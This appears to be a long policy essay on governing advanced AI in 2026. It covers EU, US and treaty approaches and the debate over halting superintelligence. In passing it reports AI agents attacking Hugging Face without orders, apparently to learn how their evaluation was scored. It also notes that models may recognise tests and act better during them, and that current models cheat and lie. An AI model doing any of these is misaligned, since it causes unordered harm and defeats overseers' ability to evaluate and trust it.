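Estimates of the current doubling time for task length range from 89 days to 4.2 months (about 128 days). METR gave the lower figure in January for the period since 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the higher one in May for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At those rates, task length would have grown to 1.6 to 1.9 times its June level by the day the Australian government found out, and to 1.8 to 2.4 times by the hearing. These multiples are extrapolations, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours, which the strongest models have already reached,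 unreliable with its current tasks.

More than three quarters of the 110 days had passed before the government knew anything. Parliament then held its hearing within 26 days, although a hearing is still some way from a decision. The delay arose mainly because officials could not see what had happened, which a faster legislature would not have changed. Earlier notice could also have helped elsewhere. If OpenAI had discovered the access and reported it within 15 days, governments would have had a warning about its agents by 3 July, eight days before OpenAI agents began their attack on Hugging Face.

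That attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, is a second test. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI then investigated itself, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident. All three published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Unlike the federal board that investigates airliner crashes in the United States, the two nonprofits had no legal authority to demand evidence.

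Public bodies responded later. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. In October, about three months after the attack, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported.

No public body could have stopped an attack that was over in three days, and it is unreasonable to judge governments by that standard. They can, however, decide what a developer must have in place before it runs a risky test, much as fire codes require sprinklers. For example, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

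### Enforcing the decision

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

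By early December the office had used only the mildest of these powers. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of requests in August. In one, it asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies it had questioned about safety.

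Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI had predicted that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Four of those months have passed without a fine or a formal case against either company.

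Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and this uncertainty is one reason for caution. The Act is structured like a product safety law, so many of its duties begin when a company places a product on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pretraining run until the model is retired. Its spokesman added that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

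The Commission has a good argument that a developer can breach its duty to assess a model's risks long before the model goes on sale. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the summer's incidents as breaches of this kind, despite the Act's exemptions for research, but no court has ruled on the question. If the critics are right, the Act is weakest on powerful models that a company uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous. Pandit warns that even with released models, a developer can say it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another.

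Political pressure from a company's home government can also leave a regulator with less power than its statute suggests. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. An EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

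**State laws in the US.** SB 53 lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but gives the state no power to stop a release. For the same company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue, so the law's force comes mainly from publicity. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026). Amodei groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, as transparency legislation.

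**The White House Accord.** On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- controls on its models during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
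- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company can therefore choose both its auditor and the standard the auditor applies.

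On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting to review their compliance. These dates make the Accord more useful than a general promise because a missed deadline is easier to prove than poor safety work. It is too early to tell whether the companies will meet them.

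An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In principle, it could treat published safety promises the same way. That would give voluntary commitments some legal force, but also give cautious developers a reason to promise less.

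Proposals in Congress would go further than any of these measures.

### Answering to the public

The political scientist Mark Bovens divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. A regulator is accountable in this sense if the public can find out what it did, someone can make it explain itself, and it faces consequences for doing badly.

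The AI Office is weakest on transparency. The Commission says its rules have already forced developers to hand over information, but its spokesman declined to give The New Indian Express any details. Some secrecy is justified, since a public list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. Many countries handle the same problem in intelligence work by letting a committee of legislators see secret material on the public's behalf.

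The EU does better on answerability. The European Parliament can question the Commission, and the four members who complained about gaps in the Act did so publicly. An advisory forum, with one chair for commercial interests and another for non-commercial ones, also receives updates on enforcement. Parliament's strongest sanction is to remove the whole Commission through a vote of censure, which is far too blunt for a dispute about one model.

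Ordinary people have little direct access to the EU's AI Office. Its complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security. Insiders can use the whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. A patient whose records an AI agent had opened would belong to neither group. The patient might also find it hard to win in court, because the EU has shelved rules that would have made it easier to hold AI developers liable for harm.

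The White House Accord provides for even less. Auditors report to a committee of the company's board, which answers to shareholders. On 4 October, Trump announced the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials. It is to consult consumer groups, religious organisations and companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by 1 February 2027.

### Can people govern something that outthinks them?

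More staff, better access and clearer laws could remedy most of the weaknesses described so far. Rost doubts that these would be enough to govern a superintelligence. He argues that theories of government have always assumed cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental abilities. He thinks writers rarely state this assumption because it has always held.

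His test case is a superintelligence that has authority over people and one limited task, such as checking whether states keep a treaty. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it and must renew its mandate from time to time. He assumes it at least tries to do its job, so that any failure he finds is one of governance, not alignment.

Rost starts with how people control expert institutions today. A legislature knows less about monetary policy than the central bank, but with the help of its own economists it can see whether inflation is near the target, question the bank's governor and influence who gets the post next. These checks are independent, so if the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still judge its results and replace its leaders.

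He then supposes that the gap is so large that the overseers can no longer follow the AI's reasons or tell whether its results are good. They may keep the legal right to switch the system off, but they have no way to know when to object or use that right. Every check relied on the same ability to judge the AI's work, so all the checks weaken together.

Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to inspect, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not follow even with full access. Research may supply the missing tools. He thinks institutional design could help with other problems, such as a mandate that keeps growing or the danger of relying on a single system, but incomprehensible reasoning would need a new theory of what makes power legitimate.

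In capable governance the roles are reversed, and people govern the AI. Rost argues that here too, the checks fail together wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding the system.

Rost considers the objection that he builds in his conclusion by applying democratic standards to something he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards, so not everything fails them. This answers only part of the objection. He calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge well enough for the checks to work, so a radical gap defeats oversight almost by definition. His argument cannot establish whether real AI systems will reach that point.

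#### Governing experts without matching them

Regulators routinely govern people with more expertise than they have. The FAA regulates Boeing, although its staff are not better at designing aircraft than Boeing's engineers. A medicines regulator can approve a drug even if nobody fully understands how it works, because a trial compares patients who took it with patients who did not. Both regulators need to be able to check results, which is usually easier than producing them.

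This reply is strong for now. In 2026 regulators govern companies run by people, and an official with the documents and enough training can follow what an engineer did. When the AI Office struggles, it is because it has too few staff, gets access late and faces political pressure. These problems can arise even when regulators are as intelligent as those they regulate.

Capable governance still depends on honest information from the companies it oversees. The FAA had left much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that its employees had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved.

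For more capable AI, the comparison fails in three ways. One is that testing assumes the thing tested will behave the same way afterwards. An AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave better during it. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their evaluation was scored.

Testing also depends on regulators knowing which dangers to look for. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that approval systems borrowed from aviation, medicines and nuclear power suit products whose risks people can specify and contain in advance. AI systems adapt, connect to other systems and produce new behaviour. A pass therefore gives less assurance than it would for an aircraft part, but testing is still useful because a model that fails a known test is dangerous.

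Finally, judging by results works only if the results arrive in time and bad ones do little harm. A central bank that misses its inflation target for a year can correct course, but a government cannot wait for a record of catastrophes before it decides whether a superintelligence is safe. Medicines regulators avoid this problem by relying on small, slow trials. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. At the present pace of AI development, a model would be obsolete long before such a trial ended.

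#### Regulators that use AI

Regulators could also use AI to narrow the gap. One model could read millions of lines of another model's activity logs and point an inspector to the few that look suspicious. The inspector would then judge only those lines, which is much easier than judging the whole system. Research gives this idea some support. Rost cites work in which weaker supervisors partly oversee stronger models, and he suggests that several AI systems could check one another.

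The method would probably help regulators with their workload, which is already a problem for an office of 125 people. It would help less with trust, because if officials cannot check the AI inspector's reasoning, they face Rost's problem again with the inspector. A simple precaution is to plant known faults in the material and count how many the inspector finds, but this only measures how well it finds faults that people already understand.

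Regulators would also need a strong enough model, and the best ones belong to the companies they regulate. Those companies keep their newest models to themselves for months, so a regulator using a public model would be inspecting a stronger system with a weaker one. Amodei has proposed that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. An inspector needs the same right against a developer, and no law described here provides it. Even then, a regulator that relied on the developer's own model could miss any flaw it shared with the system under inspection. Using a rival company's model would reduce that risk but not remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

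## The argument for stopping

If people could not oversee a superintelligence, governments could forbid anyone to build one. The argument for a halt has four premises:

1. Superintelligence built by present methods carries an unacceptable chance of loss of control.
2. Nobody can now show otherwise.
3. Governments can enforce a halt, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that they can trace.
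4. Delay costs less than the risk.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend all four and draft a treaty to put them into effect. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Many other supporters of a halt commit to less. Someone can sign a petition against superintelligence, for example, without having a view on whether inspectors could find every chip.

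### Kinds of halt

| Kind | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of fixed length | A date | The pause of at least six months that an open letter requested in March 2023 |
| Conditional ban | Proof that stated conditions hold | The Statement on Superintelligence |
| Permanent ban | Only a new law | The ban on superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill |
| Cap on training size | A decision to raise the cap | The limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty |

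A pause of fixed length is the least demanding option for developers, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has made AI safer. A conditional ban avoids this problem, but someone has to judge whether the conditions have been met. A cap on training size is the easiest to check, since inspectors can count operations without deciding whether a model is superintelligent, but training size is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

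A halt can also start with data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March, would stop the construction of new ones until Congress passes safeguards against AI's dangers.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and public opinion

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited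 scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right.

The Statement leaves open the hardest questions, which are who would decide when scientists agree and who would enforce the prohibition. Leaving them open probably helped it attract such different people.

The institute also published a poll of Americans in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position, 5% supported the status quo, and 31% chose neither, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The institute is a party to the debate, and the wording of a question can shift answers about an unfamiliar technology, but wording alone would not easily explain so wide a gap. The poll is weak evidence of support for any particular halt, because a person can want proof of safety first and still oppose prison terms for developers or a treaty with China.

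### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between the bill's announcement and the September press release. At the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Axios reported that the company's president thought it might qualify as AGI. The permanent ban might therefore have covered a product already on the market. The September press release, reprinted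 in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

Even the later definition is wider than the usual one, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. A model could meet the later definition by slightly exceeding people in just over half of all domains, and someone would have to decide how to count them.

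Besides permanently banning superintelligence, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

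Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it, so the deception clause, read strictly, could cover models now on sale. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

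Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November, which improves its chances of a hearing. President Trump could still veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

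### The lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Suing under California's unfair competition law, they argue that the companies endanger public health, interfere with other people's computer systems, and have forced the nonprofits to divert resources to deal with the threat.

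Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. They also cite a California law that prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously.

An injunction would need no new law, but it fits the problem badly. It would bind only five American companies. It would also lock in their current ranking, since the company in fifth place could not build a model as good as one its rivals already sell. And before a company trained a model, a judge would need to know whether it would be more capable than the last. Scher and colleagues say nobody can predict this with confidence, which is why their proposal limits compute instead.

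The Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar bill in September because it wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Seven weeks later it joined a lawsuit seeking a freeze with no date or condition for ending it.

State governments have asked courts for conditional limits. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

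### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. Countries that joined would promise not to build superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce one, they would also stop work that brings it closer. The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
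| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

A lower limit, 10²³ operations, applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Many have published weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but they can stop anyone from improving them much.

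The cap is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the cap. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill starts at ten times the cap.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility open to inspectors. Each country would also update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

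The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. A cluster that small needs about a week to perform 10²² operations, so it would take about a hundred weeks to reach 10²⁴. Anyone trying to exceed the cap in secret would therefore have to wait almost two years or connect many small clusters. To prevent the latter, the draft treats chips in different places as one cluster if a fast network joins them.

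Developers could still build more capable models under a limit on compute, because a better algorithm gets more capability from the same number of operations. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make general-purpose models more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

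The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would manage inspections, and in an emergency its director could immediately tighten the limits for up to 30 days. Countries would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and then, if necessary, with other means of disrupting the project.

Countries could start with measures to build confidence and share information, as they have in past arms control, and add restrictions as political support grew. The restrictions could end once alignment research had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that its methods worked, but that might take decades.

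Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would have drawbacks. People would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### Is the danger great enough, and who has to prove it?

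The technical case for danger begins with training, which sets a model's weights without anyone writing its goals. As a result, Scher and colleagues argue, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in a new situation. Developers also can't edit the weights to give the model a chosen goal. They have not managed to stop current models from cheating on tasks, which should be much easier than controlling a superintelligence. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, agents did serious damage that nobody had ordered. The attack supports this part of the argument, but it does not show that a more capable system would try to take power.

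Supporters of a halt also cite experts' estimates. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Common Dreams reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, estimates a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. In 2025, Amodei suggested a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

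These numbers are opinions. There are no past superintelligences to check them against, and the people quoted are not all estimating the same outcome. The numbers matter mainly because they show that the argument doesn't depend much on pessimists. Nobody would license a nuclear reactor whose own builder thought it had a one in four chance of ending in disaster. According to the complaint that Athrappully describes, Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

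Amodei nevertheless opposes a halt, partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His rule lets development continue until the developer is convinced that it is unsafe, whereas a conditional ban stops development until other people agree that it is safe, so the choice between them matters most while the evidence is too thin to settle the question. The ban seems better suited to superintelligence, because a company can recall a faulty product but might be unable to recall a system that had escaped control. The case for a ban is much weaker for less capable models, which developers can still switch off.

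Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that testing each model before release, instead of stopping development, will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reported.

Another objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it would already be dangerous. People would also have to trust the AI's work or find a way to get useful research from a system they didn't trust. The objection has gained some force since they wrote, because Claude now does most of the work on about a quarter of Anthropic's research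 tasks. But people supervise those tasks and can usually check the results, while nobody yet knows how to check a claimed solution for aligning a superintelligence.

### Could governments enforce it?

Frontier training is easier to find than most prohibited activities. It takes thousands of expensive chips, a few companies make nearly all of them, and large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. Inspectors have done comparable work. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons.

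Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show only that inspections are possible, not that they would succeed here. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. An AI treaty would therefore have to work better than the nuclear treaties they model it on.

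Progress in algorithms is a more serious problem. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the 10²⁴ cap after one year. After two years, a run at the cap would achieve what took nine times as many operations at the start, and the gap between the cap and the Sanders-Casar threshold would have almost disappeared. A single discovery can also bring large gains. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth roughly two years of progress. Eventually ordinary home computers could become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor those.

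Their reply is the ban on research, without which the cap would become ineffective within a few years. The ban was easier to imagine in 2025 than it is now, because it assumes that governments can keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do this work. By autumn 2026, AI agents were doing a growing share of it. Inspectors can interview researchers, but they would need access to activity logs to learn what thousands of agents had been doing.

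Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more invasive measures. They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025. A halt may still be enforceable, but it would now probably require monitoring how people use the strongest existing models.

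Amodei calls stopping both "infeasible" and "undesirable", and his most relevant reason on feasibility is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This objection is strong against a country that stops alone. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. The objection is weaker against their treaty, which would stop both countries together. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate a deal with China. The Sanders-Casar bill would likewise start a domestic pause at once and require efforts to seek agreements abroad, so Amodei's objection applies more strongly to the bill than to the treaty.

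### Does delay cost less than the risk?

A halt would postpone whatever good superintelligence might do, such as curing diseases. Supporters reply that people would keep the AI they already have. According to Roll Call, Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. The draft treaty also allows specialised models for medicine. But people who died during a halt would still miss the benefits of superintelligence altogether.

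A rough calculation shows how long a halt could last and still save more lives than it loses. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, the most generous assumption possible about its benefits. About 62 million people die each year. A 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 820 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of ordinary deaths. If only people now alive count, a halt that removed the whole risk would be worth up to 13 years of delay, and one that removed half of it would be worth between six and seven.

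Real benefits would be smaller and arrive more slowly, which justifies a longer halt. So does any concern for future generations, since extinction would prevent them from existing. The premise therefore makes a convincing case for a halt of several years, if the 10% estimate is roughly right and the halt works. Justifying a halt of several decades requires a higher estimate of the risk, modest expectations of the benefits, or considerable weight on the interests of people not yet born.

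Enforcement also creates political problems. Under the draft treaty, a French university would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector to run 16 H100 chips on a single model for more than about a week. Its own government might have no vote on the rules. States would also monitor thousands of researchers, and a government could easily use that power against its critics.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and multilateral controls would limit abuse. Their answer is convincing if the alternative is an unregulated race, but less so if the alternative is laws that would slow the companies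 down without policing research around the world, since such laws might also prevent a few people from gaining that much control.

### A halt needs institutions too

Stopping advanced AI would also require new institutions or expertise, though people often present it as the simple alternative to building institutions. The Sanders-Casar bill creates a cabinet department and pauses advanced AI until that department is ready to work. The draft treaty sets up an international body with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research. The lawsuit uses an existing court, but the court would need technical experts to find out whether the companies were obeying.

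Under a halt, officials enforce a cap by counting chips and operations, which is far simpler than judging whether a new model is safe. They also avoid Rost's problem of overseeing a system they cannot understand, because nobody is allowed to build one. This helps governments with as little expertise as they had in 2026.

Other tasks become harder. The EU's AI Office has trouble getting full information from a few cooperative companies, while the treaty's inspectors would have to find hidden chips in countries that did not want them found. The inspectors would also have to be ready from the start, since a few months' gap could be enough for a secret training run. Accountability is also weak, because the director of the technical body answers to two governments, one of which does not answer to voters.

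Governments will need expertise again when someone proposes to lift the halt. Before a halt is lifted, the Statement requires scientific consensus, the draft treaty suggests proven alignment methods, and the Sanders-Casar bill requires working rules for advanced AI. In each case, officials must be able to tell a sound safety argument from a poor one while companies and governments that want to resume development press them to approve. A halt gives officials more time to learn this, but the time will help only if governments use it to fund the research and train the staff.

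## The argument for accepting superintelligence

A halt makes sense only if people can prevent superintelligence and would gain by waiting. Those who accept superintelligence deny at least one of these conditions, and a few also want AI systems to take charge. People often conflate these claims in public debate, although each could be true without the others.

| Position | Claim | What a supporter can still believe |
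|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does | It will be a disaster |
| Early benefit | People now alive would be better off if it came soon | Governments could prevent it |
| Handover | AI systems should in the end make society's main decisions | Developers should take decades to get there |

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made the case for inevitability in a 2024 essay. He argued that there is no "we" that can choose where AI goes as one person could, because "the world is not governed by a singular mind", a passage that the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes. He did not conclude that people have no say at all.

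Money, rivalry and the spread of knowledge all support his view. A stronger model attracts customers and investors, and developers have committed huge sums that they can recover only by selling more. Anthropic alone has made deals for $500 billion of compute, according to a list by its critic Nathan Calvin included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

A company that holds back also loses ground to its rivals every week, so none wants to slow down first, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. In 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. As knowledge spreads and algorithms improve, more people could build what only a few companies can build now.

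Because of these pressures, a developer who stops alone achieves little, but developers might still be able to stop together. No single country could have saved the ozone layer by banning the gases that damaged it, yet under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 countries together ended almost all production of them. That was easier than stopping AI, because manufacturers soon had substitutes to sell. Still, it shows that a group can sometimes stop what no single actor can. To conclude that AI cannot be stopped, one also has to assume that no large enough group can make an agreement and keep it.

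This extra premise is doubtful for American companies. Congress could bind all of them with one law, and then none would have to move first. Some of the people building AI would apparently welcome that, since the writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom thezvi quotes, says that some in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. Without a law, companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition rules, and Amodei wants at least a waiver from these, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that any company that wants to slow down can do so without permission. The pauses of 2026 show that this is possible for a few weeks at a time, but rivalry makes a longer pause by one company much harder. The premise is more plausible for rival states, because no common legislature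 can bind them.

The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is also more convincing over a century than over a decade. A worldwide ban with a 2% chance of failing each year would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years, but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project similarly thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. Someone can therefore believe that superintelligence will come eventually and still want governments to choose when, and under what rules.

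### Would people gain from an early arrival?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed case that delaying superintelligence would mean more deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could reverse ageing and cure the diseases that kill most of them.

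His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it lengthens the average life when

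(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

That number depends heavily on the length of the new lives and on counting a year in the distant future as fully as next year. Many economists discount future benefits, and Bostrom uses 3% a year as a medium rate. In his formula, this has the same effect as adding three percentage points to the death rate both before and after superintelligence. Working through the formula gives these limits:

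| Life expectancy with superintelligence | Discount rate | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
| 60 years | None | 33% |
| 60 years | 3% | 15% |

If life also became twice as good, the 44% limit would rise to 72%. All these limits are far above the risk people accept from any other technology.

#### How long to wait

Few supporters of a halt want to give up superintelligence for ever, so it is more useful to compare building it now with building it later. Bostrom's second model covers this choice. Each year of delay gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people who would have lived to benefit die in the meantime. Bostrom sets the death rate at 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life.

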